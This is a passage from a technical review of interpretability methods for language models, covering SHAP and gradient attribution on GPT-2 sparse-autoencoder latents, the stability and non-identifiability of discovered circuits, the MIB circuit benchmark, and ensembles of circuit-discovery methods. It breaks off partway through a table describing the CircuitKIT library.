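Some gradient scores explain a probe's predictions instead of the language model's. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to classify film reviews as positive or negative from 32,768 latents in GPT-2 small. It then scored each latent's contribution to the probe's prediction with integrated gradients, gradient × input and SHAP, which averages how much an input adds to the prediction over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

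With the neural-network probe, the three methods agreed fairly well (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). To compare the methods' results with effects on GPT-2 itself, the researchers steered 116 latents one at a time at the last token and measured the change in logit("wonderful") − logit("awful").

| Score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
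| Linear probe: SHAP and both gradient scores | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Neural-network probe: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural-network probe: integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural-network probe: gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The attribution methods gave some indication of which latents had large effects but not whether those effects were positive or negative, while the linear probe's weights gave some indication of the sign but not the size.

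The formula suggests why the averaged scores did so badly on direction. For a linear probe, all three methods give latent j the score

wⱼ (x̄ⱼ − μⱼ)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight, x̄ⱼ is the latent's average activation over 2,000 reviews and μⱼ is its average over 100 other reviews, which serves as the reference value. Both samples come at random from the same collection, so the difference between their averages is mostly sampling noise. Suppose wⱼ is 2 and the averages are 0.30 and 0.35. The score is −0.10, although a higher activation makes the probe's prediction more positive. With a different 100 reviews and an average of 0.25, it would be +0.10.

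Scores for individual reviews avoid this averaging. The researchers ablated latents that were active on a given review and compared the effects with that review's own SHAP scores. These scores had an average correlation with the direction of the effects of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, whereas the averaged scores had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44. The correlations for individual reviews are still low, perhaps because a probe can use information that GPT-2 does not use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

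The team also edited 100 pairs of texts to create known changes in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP distinguished between latents whose activations had changed and random other latents with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.52, barely above chance, although GPT-2's own output moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. An attribution score can therefore miss the latents involved when the important change is a removal.

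### Are gradient scores better?

All of these studies judged latents by changing activations and measuring the effect. Attribution scores estimate that effect, so they have an advantage over scores that describe how latents vary with the output. This advantage matters to someone who wants to steer or ablate, but steering and ablation are limited as tests of what the model normally uses.

A different test can reverse which method does better. In Tiwari and colleagues' work, latents aligned with the probe shifted its output about three times as much as the latents with the highest gradients. A monitor that warns of a failure needs latents that predict the failure on new prompts, whether or not they cause it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's "keys" latent predicted GPT-2 small's mistakes well, even though removing it prevented none of them.

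Even when methods are evaluated by intervention, the result depends on which activation score the gradient scores are compared with. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten latents per task with each of six methods, then ablated each set on prompts they had not used to build the attribution sets. They compared the size of the average effect across 28 model-task combinations.

| Attribution sets compared with | Combinations where attribution had the larger effect | Average advantage (95% interval) |
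|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 28 of 28 | 1.06 (0.37 to 2.30) |
| Correlation | 28 of 28 | 0.95 (0.29 to 2.15) |
| Rank test | 28 of 28 | 0.93 (0.28 to 2.12) |
| Difference of class means | 24 of 28 | 0.72 (0.06 to 1.80) |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 | 0.49 (−0.18 to 1.44) |

The advantages are measured in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. The interval for FDFI includes zero, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect. Unlike the simpler activation scores, FDFI accounts for correlations between latents when it estimates their importance, which may reduce the omitted-variable problem.

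The researchers also built the sets in a way that favoured attribution. They chose the attribution set with the largest predicted total signed effect, so its latents tended to push the answer in the same direction. The correlation, rank-test, class-mean and coefficient sets contained the latents with the largest absolute scores. Ablating such a set can produce a small average effect even if each latent has a large one, because the effects can cancel.

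## If two methods return different circuits, must one be wrong?

Not necessarily. Two circuits for the same task can differ for three reasons other than a mistake in one of them:

- The circuits may depend on which prompts the researcher happened to use, which is sampling noise.
- The model may contain several sets of edges that can each do the task alone.
- The circuits may describe one computation in different ways.

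If the circuits differ because of noise, they should become more alike as the researcher adds prompts. If several circuits are sufficient, each should work when run alone. If the circuits describe the same computation, the edges that differ between them should be interchangeable.

### How much of the difference is sampling noise?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each IOI prompt. For each edge, they computed the coefficient of variation of its effect across prompts, CV = σ/|μ|, where μ is the mean effect and σ is the standard deviation. The CV was often close to 0.5, but it often exceeded 1 when they replaced the measured effects with EAP's gradient estimates.

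The average can still be reliable despite this variation. The standard error of a mean over n independent prompts is σ/√n, so with 100 prompts, a CV of 0.5 gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a CV of 1 gives 10%. Errors of that size would rarely make a weak edge score above a strong one, but they can reorder edges near the cutoff and so change which edges the circuit includes.

The researchers reran the search on varied sets of prompts to see how much the circuits themselves change. *Circuit error* is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The figures are averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

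| Prompts used for each new search | Mean Jaccard similarity between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn with replacement from the original set (a bootstrap) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Newly generated | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the choice of individual edges is to sampling. However, the averages are not fully comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, one of the three tasks.

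The search settings mattered too. On the task of completing a range of years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they combined scores and in their reference values returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared three edges, giving a Jaccard similarity of 0.086, while the highest possible for circuits of these sizes is 10/28, or 0.36. On IOI, seven versions returned circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Differences between circuits that perform this badly are weak evidence that the model has several working ones.

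Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report the average Jaccard similarity and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error over bootstrap samples, to justify their settings, and to try other settings and corruption strengths. These checks would show how stable a circuit is, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that changes in less important edges could hide a stable core. They measured exact effects only for IOI in GPT-2 small, so the evidence about the other models comes from gradient estimates.

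In GPT-2 small, the similarities between bootstrap circuits sometimes formed separate clusters, as if the search were switching between a few distinct solutions rather than varying around a single circuit.

### Circuits that share few edges but both work

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such solutions deliberately. They used DiscoGP, a mask optimisation method that gives each edge e a learnable number ℓₑ. The method rewards circuits that do the task alone, contain few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit R, the team searched again with an extra penalty:

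L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(ℓₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and σ(ℓₑ) is close to 1 for an edge the new circuit is likely to keep. The penalty therefore rises with each edge the new circuit reuses. The team zero-ablated all excluded edges and calls a circuit that works under these conditions a *sheaf*.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search found circuits A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both made the correct name more probable than the wrong one on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges (Jaccard similarity 0.041). That is about twice the 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would be expected to share, given the model's 32,491 edges, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. For eight other tasks, covering grammar and Python documentation, they found pairs of circuits with similarities of 0.05 to 0.11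 and accuracies of at least 91.3%.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect such pairs. Suppose edges a, b, c and d add 2, 1, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is positive. Then {a, b} and {c, d} share no edges, but each gives a total of 3 and the right answer, as does the full model with a total of 6. A real model has so many possible sets of edges that some with little overlap will have nearly equal totals. The proof assumes that edge contributions add approximately linearly and that the right answer's margin is large enough that small differences don't change the answer.

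In this example, either pair is sufficient, but neither explains how the full model reaches 6. The accuracy measure in the IOI test has the same weakness, because it doesn't require a circuit to reproduce the size of the logit difference.

The team's own results also suggest that A and B are not independent. When the team removed A from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges were still in place. If B were a separate mechanism working alongside A, the model should have kept answering correctly. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or other edges may interfere once A is gone.

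Twenty searches with the overlap penalty returned circuits that averaged about 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take the small intersection as evidence against a common core, although 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy. Three of the 11 form a path from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output, and this path alone reached 86.7%. Removing these three edges lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. The team found working circuits without them only after splitting the IOI prompts into two groups by the order of the names.

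It would be surprising if the model normally used this path, because Wang and colleagues found that the same head usually makes the right name less likely. The path feeds the head's values but not the queries and keys that determine where it attends, so the head cannot adjust its attention to the prompt. If the head suppresses every name it reads, it will suppress the repeated name twice, which could be enough to favour the other one. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

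Other search methods also returned varying circuits for IOI. ACDC's circuit changed when the team changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. Under patching, its circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. EAP's circuits changed when the team replaced the names in the prompts, but sampling noise could explain that result equally well.

The results for *Edge Pruning*, another mask optimisation method, suggest that the number of acceptable circuits depends on the criterion they must meet. The least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.06 when circuits only had to choose the right answer, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's output distribution.

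The most thorough evidence of non-identifiability comes from much smaller networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises one such study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Méloux and co-authors trained small networks on Boolean functions and checked every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal states under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Because the search was exhaustive, neither noise nor a poor search algorithm can explain the result.

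### One mechanism behind many circuits

Circuits with different edges may still do the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must predict D. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

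If the models copied rare and common words in different ways, the edges found only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. The researchers tested this by starting with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and adding the edges specific to one condition. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, 97%, is the *transfer efficiency*. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point.

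Most of the structural differences also arose when word frequency stayed the same. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.37, but circuits from different samples of the same band reached only 0.39. About nine in ten condition-specific edges appeared in just one of the three samples.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Six of the ten models learned both rules and relied on different components for each, as separate ablations confirmed.

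| | Copying common and rare words | Copying and memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity within a condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Jaccard similarity between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The circuits also shared a core of edges, but this core was too small when it included only edges found in every condition. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement had similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%.

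These results about the core depend on testing only the selected edges. Many evaluations instead keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, keeping those extra edges raised the accuracy of the core, the edges found in all five conditions, by 85 percentage points, which made an incomplete core look almost complete.

Finally, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers report the result for the layer where copying worked best, which was usually near the end of the model. By that layer, the residual stream may already contain the answer, and two different computations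 could write it in the same form.

Similarly, the transfer tests show that the circuits are not specialised by word frequency, but two different copying algorithms could both work on all five conditions. The stronger evidence for a single algorithm is that the shared edges include most of the known copying mechanism. This mechanism consists of heads that attend to the previous token and *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it.

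### Do the two findings conflict?

The two papers agree that many different sets of edges in a single model can each do the same task, but they disagree, mainly about what to call a mechanism. Chen and colleagues count different sets of edges as different mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts them as one mechanism if the parts that differ are interchangeable.

The two studies also used different methods to obtain differing circuits. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap and set the excluded edges to zero, whereas the Pythia study ran an ordinary search and replaced excluded activations with values from corrupted prompts. The Pythia circuits overlapped much more, so they are not evidence that circuits sharing only 4% of their edges compute the answer in the same way. But the 11 edges common to all 20 of Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits fit the idea of a small core surrounded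 by substitutable edges. Comparing the internal states of circuits A and B, or adding B's extra edges to the core of A, would test whether the two findings describe the same thing.

### Consistent and specific circuits

We may learn little about a task from even a stable core if the model needs those components for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. They used 1,000 prompts per task and, for each prompt, selected the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit contained every node selected on at least half of the prompts.

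They defined *consistency* as the average share of a prompt's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They defined *specificity* as how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Nodes | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
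| Individual MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but not specific to their tasks. Many of their nodes were MLP blocks, which probably do work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Ablating a neuron circuit usually harmed its own task most, although ablating the one for IOI did not lower accuracy. However, different prompts selected mostly different neurons. A preliminary test with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

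The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG selected more MLP blocks and more components from early layers. Some of the disagreement between methods therefore comes from a bias toward certain components, whatever the task. High overlap between two runs of the same method may also reflect that bias.

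### One task can have several mechanisms

A search usually averages scores over all prompts, so it can also combine several mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by mixing addition prompts with prompts for *entity binding*, in which the model has to recall, for example, which object is in box D. The researchers ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

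| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found for the mixture of addition and entity binding performed at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, but it did not reveal a shared mechanism. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher could not have told from its faithfulness scores that it combined two circuits.

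The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words. For each pair of variants, they tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

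Of the 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one circuit might contain the other's mechanism as well as its own, or the two might share only some parts. Overlap doesn't help to interpret it, since the median Jaccard similarity was nearly the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and both ways (0.54).

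These results can be reconciled with the Pythia study, because changing word frequency left the copying rule intact, while changing an object's position or the sentence structure may change what the model has to compute. Two methods tested on different mixtures of prompts could therefore return different circuits because each mixture favoured a different mechanism.

### Models with a known mechanism

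Nobody knows the true mechanism in a pretrained model, so researchers also test their methods on models they have built with a known mechanism. The tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues used to compare ablations came from *Tracr*, a compiler that turns programs into transformers. *InterpBench* is a collection of partly artificial models, each with a specified circuit.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether a good score identifies the right circuit, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained models. The researchers ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and another mask optimisation method, and kept as many edges as the reference circuit had. For InterpBench, the reference was the known circuit. They then patched everything outside each circuit and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

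On all ten InterpBench models, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model's answers at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did. The known circuit agreed on 97.3% to 100% of answers, while EAP-IG's averages ranged from 99.7% to 100%. On one model, all four methods scored higher on average than the known circuit, so a researcher who chose the circuit with the best score would have rejected the correct one. This may be partly because the researchers gave each component in the known circuit all of its outgoing edges. If the mechanism doesn't need some of those edges, a method could choose the same number of edges and match the model more closely.

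The circuit with the better faithfulness score, measured here by KL divergence, can also be the one that matches fewer of the model's answers. On the four tasks in pretrained models, with patching, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of equal-sized circuits, depending on the method that had found them. Most of these mistakes were small, since the better-scoring circuit's agreement with the model was on average only one or two percentage points lower.

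With zero ablation, the mistakes could be much larger. In one InterpBench model, the researchers compared the known circuit with versions that had some edges swapped. The altered version scored better on faithfulness in 71.7% of comparisons, although those versions matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With patching, the altered version scored better in only 1.1% of comparisons.

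The researchers attribute these mistakes to the signals that replace everything outside the circuit. The circuit's own components depend on those signals, so one circuit can score higher because the replacements disrupt it less. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the worse circuit had scored higher on faithfulness. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, gave the better circuit the higher score, and the change held on new prompts. Trying up to 50 sets per case made success easier, but the result still shows that the replacements can determine which circuit scores higher.

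Agreement with the model's answers is also an indirect test of the mechanism, because it too relies on patching and measures only the output. In InterpBench, researchers can compare a circuit's edges with the known ones, but results there may be too optimistic for ordinary language models. Across the four methods, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness with patching in 18.0% of pairs from pretrained models and 8.7% of pairs from InterpBench, although the tasks and candidate circuits also differed between the two groups.

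## Does running several methods together give better results?

Researchers run several methods together for three reasons:

- A fast score can narrow down the candidates for a slower test.
- One method may find what another misses.
- Agreement between methods may make a finding more credible.

With millions of latents, researchers often have to use one method to narrow the candidates before applying another. The evidence for combining scores or checking whether methods agree is mixed. Combined scores have produced better circuits on some tasks and worse ones on others, and agreement between similar methods adds little evidence.

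### Narrowing down the candidates

Suppose an SAE has two million latents. Steering with each of them on 100 prompts would take 200 million runs of the model, while steering with a shortlist of 100 takes 10,000. At 100 runs a second, the full set would take 23 days and the shortlist less than two minutes. Computing attribution scores for the shortlist adds about 300 passes, three for each prompt.

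The later test can only find what is on the shortlist. If 20 latents affect the behaviour and the shortlist includes 12 of them, even a perfect steering test will find only 12. Some omissions are systematic. For example, attribution scores miss any latent that is equally active on the clean and corrupted prompts, so a longer shortlist based on the same score would probably miss it too.

Researchers can test a random sample of the latents they left out of the shortlist, but this will only reveal a problem if many of those latents affect the behaviour. If none of 300 sampled latents does, the 95% upper limit on the share that do is about 1%, so up to about 20,000 out of two million could still affect it. Building the shortlist from two scores that miss different latents is more practical. Testing two lists of 100 latents requires at most 20,000 runs.

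### Finding what another method misses

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used gradients, activations and interventions in turn. They started with an attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained 1,182 of the roughly 2.5 million latents in a public set of cross-layer transcoders. They recorded these latents' activations on five related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and grouped the latents by where they fired. For example, one group always fired on "Texas", and another fired just before "Austin". Using fixed rules, they placed 458 latents in eight groups.

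To test the groups, they gave the model the same kind of prompt for each of the other 49 states. They suppressed latents for that state, amplified latents from the Dallas graph, and counted the case as solved if the model answered "Austin". The table compares different sets of amplified Dallas latents.

| Dallas latents amplified | Cases solved (of 49) | Average number amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
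| Groups made by a person | 38 | 4.0 |
| 10 most influential in the graph | 3 | 10 |
| 21 most influential | 3 | 21 |
| 100 most influential | 6 | 100 |
| 200 most influential | 1 | 200 |
| Person's groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

Influence in the graph was a poor guide on its own, even though about 90% of the 21 most influential latents belonged to one of the eight groups. The labels helped because they let the researchers amplify, for example, the latents for the state and the capital without those for the city. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers applied the automatic groups' labels to the influence-ranked sets, and the sets of 21, 100 and 200 latents solved 63%, 69% and 82% of cases. The labels, which came from activations, therefore added information that the gradient-based ranking lacked.

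Some of that gain came from having more attempts, since the labels gave the researchers seven combinations of groups to try instead of one. But extra attempts do not explain all of it. Amplifying every kind of group at once succeeded for 43.1% of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, compared with 4.2% for latents chosen by influence alone. Both figures include a search for the best strength.

Birardi and Paulo also report that all the methods except the shuffled control solved the same 22 of the 49 cases, only some methods solved another 26, and none solved the remaining case. These figures conflict with the corrected results in the table, where the 200 most influential latents solved only one case, so they probably come from the earlier version. If they were correct, they would suggest that the methods complement each other well.

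The correction did not change how the automatic groups and the person's groups worked, so the comparison between them is more reliable. The person's groups solved at least two cases, Missouri and North Dakota, that the automatic groups missed. Using both would therefore have solved at least 42 cases instead of 40. This gain is small, and the researchers measured it for only one target answer.

### A common benchmark for circuits

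Researchers need to test every method on the same tasks to find out whether combining methods produces better circuits. Mueller and colleagues designed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) for this purpose. Its circuit track has four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but does not test every model on every task. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so there is no successful behaviour to explain.

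MIB scores a method on circuits of many sizes, so the result does not depend on one cutoff. If Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the model's edges and f is its faithfulness, the two metrics are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the *integrated circuit performance ratio*, is higher when circuits do the task better. CMD, the *integrated circuit–model distance*, measures how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the model's edges.

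If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. If another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.8 at every size, its CPR is 1.8 and its CMD is 0.8. The second method is better for finding components that help with the task, and the first is better for explaining what the full model does.

Both metrics give equal weight to equal ranges of k, so circuits with more than 10% of the edges get 90% of the weight. A circuit small enough for a person to study has little effect on either score.

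The version of EAP-IG that blends the clean and corrupted inputs had the best average on both metrics. Plain EAP, a mask optimisation method and the version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations were competitive. Patching every edge individually measures the effects that EAP-IG estimates, but it did not always score best. For Qwen on IOI, it had a worse CMD than EAP-IG (0.49 compared with 0.03). Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for patching because it takes a long time, which may have hurt its score. They also point out that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

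### Combining edge scores

The BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop used MIB for a competition. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team tested three ways of combining existing methods (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*).

A *parallel ensemble* scores every edge with several methods and merges the scores. The merged score can be the mean, the maximum, which favours edges that any one method scores highly, or the minimum, which favours edges that all of them score highly. The mean worked best, and the team used it to combine EAP with the two versions of EAP-IG. All three methods estimate the effect of patching an edge, so the team assumed that their scores were on comparable scales. Otherwise the method with the largest scores would dominate the mean.

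A *sequential ensemble* uses the scores from one method as the starting point for another:

1. Rank the edges in each layer by the absolute value of their EAP-IG scores.
2. Convert the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge.
3. Run Edge Pruning, the mask optimisation method, for 1,000 training steps to adjust these probabilities.
4. Restore the sign of each edge's score, using either EAP-IG or the gradient with respect to the mask, because the mask itself has no sign.

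Unlike a shortlist, this allows edges with low initial scores to be added back. The *hybrid ensemble* averages the result with the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG.

The table gives the results on the competition's private test set. The first four columns of figures are CPR.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
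| EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The hybrid ensemble had the highest average CPR, but no ensemble had a lower average CMD than EAP-IG. The hybrid ensemble's circuits outperformed the full model by a wider margin but didn't match it more closely. This helps someone looking for the components that support the right answer, but it doesn't explain the whole computation any better.

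The parallel ensemble beat all three of its members on IOI, including EAP-IG, but did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple choice. Arad and colleagues list single-method CPRs on multiple choice of 0.85 for plain EAP and 0.77 for the activation version of EAP-IG, so averaging seems to have diluted the one method that worked well. The single-method figures seem to come from the public test set, so the comparison is approximate, and the private multiple-choice set has only 50 questions.

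It is also unclear how much of the sequential ensemble's gain came from combining methods. Mondorf and colleagues compared the ensemble with EAP-IG but not with Edge Pruning from its standard initialization, and Edge Pruning alone might have done as well. They also tuned the ensemble's settings separately for each model and task, using a score that rewards high CPR and low CMD.

### Combining repeated runs of one method

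In another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) combined runs of EAP-IG on ten bootstrap samples of prompts, scoring every edge on each sample. Excluding edges with average scores near zero, 9.1% changed sign between samples for GPT-2 small on IOI, and 6.5% for Qwen on multiple choice. Such an edge appears to help with the task in one sample and hinder it in another.

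To remove unstable edges, the team computed the interval

μ ± 1.96 σ/√10

where μ is the edge's mean score over the ten samples and σ is the standard deviation. They kept the edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold on one side of zero. This filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow for a 95% confidence interval.

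The table shows the effect of the filter on the validation prompts.

| Model and task | CPR before | CPR after | CMD before | CMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
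| Gemma, ARC (easy) | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

CPR rose in all six cases, but CMD got worse in four, rising more than tenfold for Qwen on IOI. The same filter can affect the two metrics differently because MIB ranks edges by signed scores for CPR and by absolute scores for CMD, so the metrics evaluate different circuits.

Nikankin and colleagues also replaced greedy edge selection with *integer linear programming*, which they used to find the connected circuit of a given size with the highest total score. They also tried reserving a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. Their chosen combinations beat the greedy method in four of six cases for each metric on the public test set, mostly by small margins. Integer linear programming found circuits with much higher total scores, but these were not significantly more faithful, which could happen if the scores themselves are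 wrong.

When the team used all three changes together, the metrics conflicted in the same way for Llama on multiple choice. CPR was 1.22, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG, but CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14.

### When does agreement add confidence?

Researchers can also combine two selections by taking their *union*, which keeps everything that either method finds, or their *intersection*, which keeps only what both find. The union includes more of the relevant latents but also more false positives, and the intersection includes fewer of both.

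Suppose 25 latents affect a behaviour and 1,000 do not. Each of two methods finds 20 of the 25 relevant latents and wrongly selects 100 of the others. If the methods make their errors independently, their selections will have 16 relevant latents and only 10 false positives in common, on average. But if they tend to make the same errors, they might share 60 false positives and both miss the same four relevant latents.

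| Selection | Relevant, independent errors | False positives, independent errors | Relevant, shared errors | False positives, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Intersection | 16 | 10 | 19 | 60 |
| Union | 24 | 190 | 21 | 140 |

With one method, 17% of the selected latents are relevant. Taking the intersection of two methods' selections raises this to 62% if their errors are independent, but only to 24% if they are shared. The union also gains less when errors are shared, finding only one more relevant latent than a single method. Yet the methods with shared errors appear to agree more, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.49 compared with 0.12 for the independent pair. High agreement can therefore be a sign that two methods have the same weaknesses.

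Methods can share errors for several reasons:

- **The approximation.** Two gradient methods may both underestimate a component where the output is saturated. This may be one reason why the gradient methods that Feldhus and colleagues tested agreed with each other much more than with ACDC.
- **The prompts.** If a model fails mostly on sentences about keys, several activation scores will rank a latent for the word "keys" highly. Their agreement repeats one coincidence in the data.
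- **The dictionary.** If an SAE has no latent for a concept, no method that ranks its latents can find one.

Bootstrapping the prompts does not remove any of these errors, because it only reduces errors that vary between samples. If half of the failing prompts mention keys, most samples will contain the same pattern.

A more independent method is useful to an ensemble only if it is accurate enough. Mondorf and colleagues tried adding *information flow routes*, which score an edge by comparing one component's output with another's input and do not estimate the effect of patching. The results were clearly weaker than EAP-IG's, so they left the method out. Three of the four members of their hybrid ensemble were therefore versions of EAP, and the fourth started from EAP-IG scores.

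### Cross-checking with CircuitKIT

CircuitKIT is a software library that makes it easier to compare methods with different assumptions. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) divides the library's 13 methods into four families.

| Family | How it scores components or connections | Prompts needed | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
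| EAP | Mostly estimates patching effects from gradients | Clean and corrupted | 10 |
| ACDC | Tests edges by removing them | Clean and corrupted | 1 |
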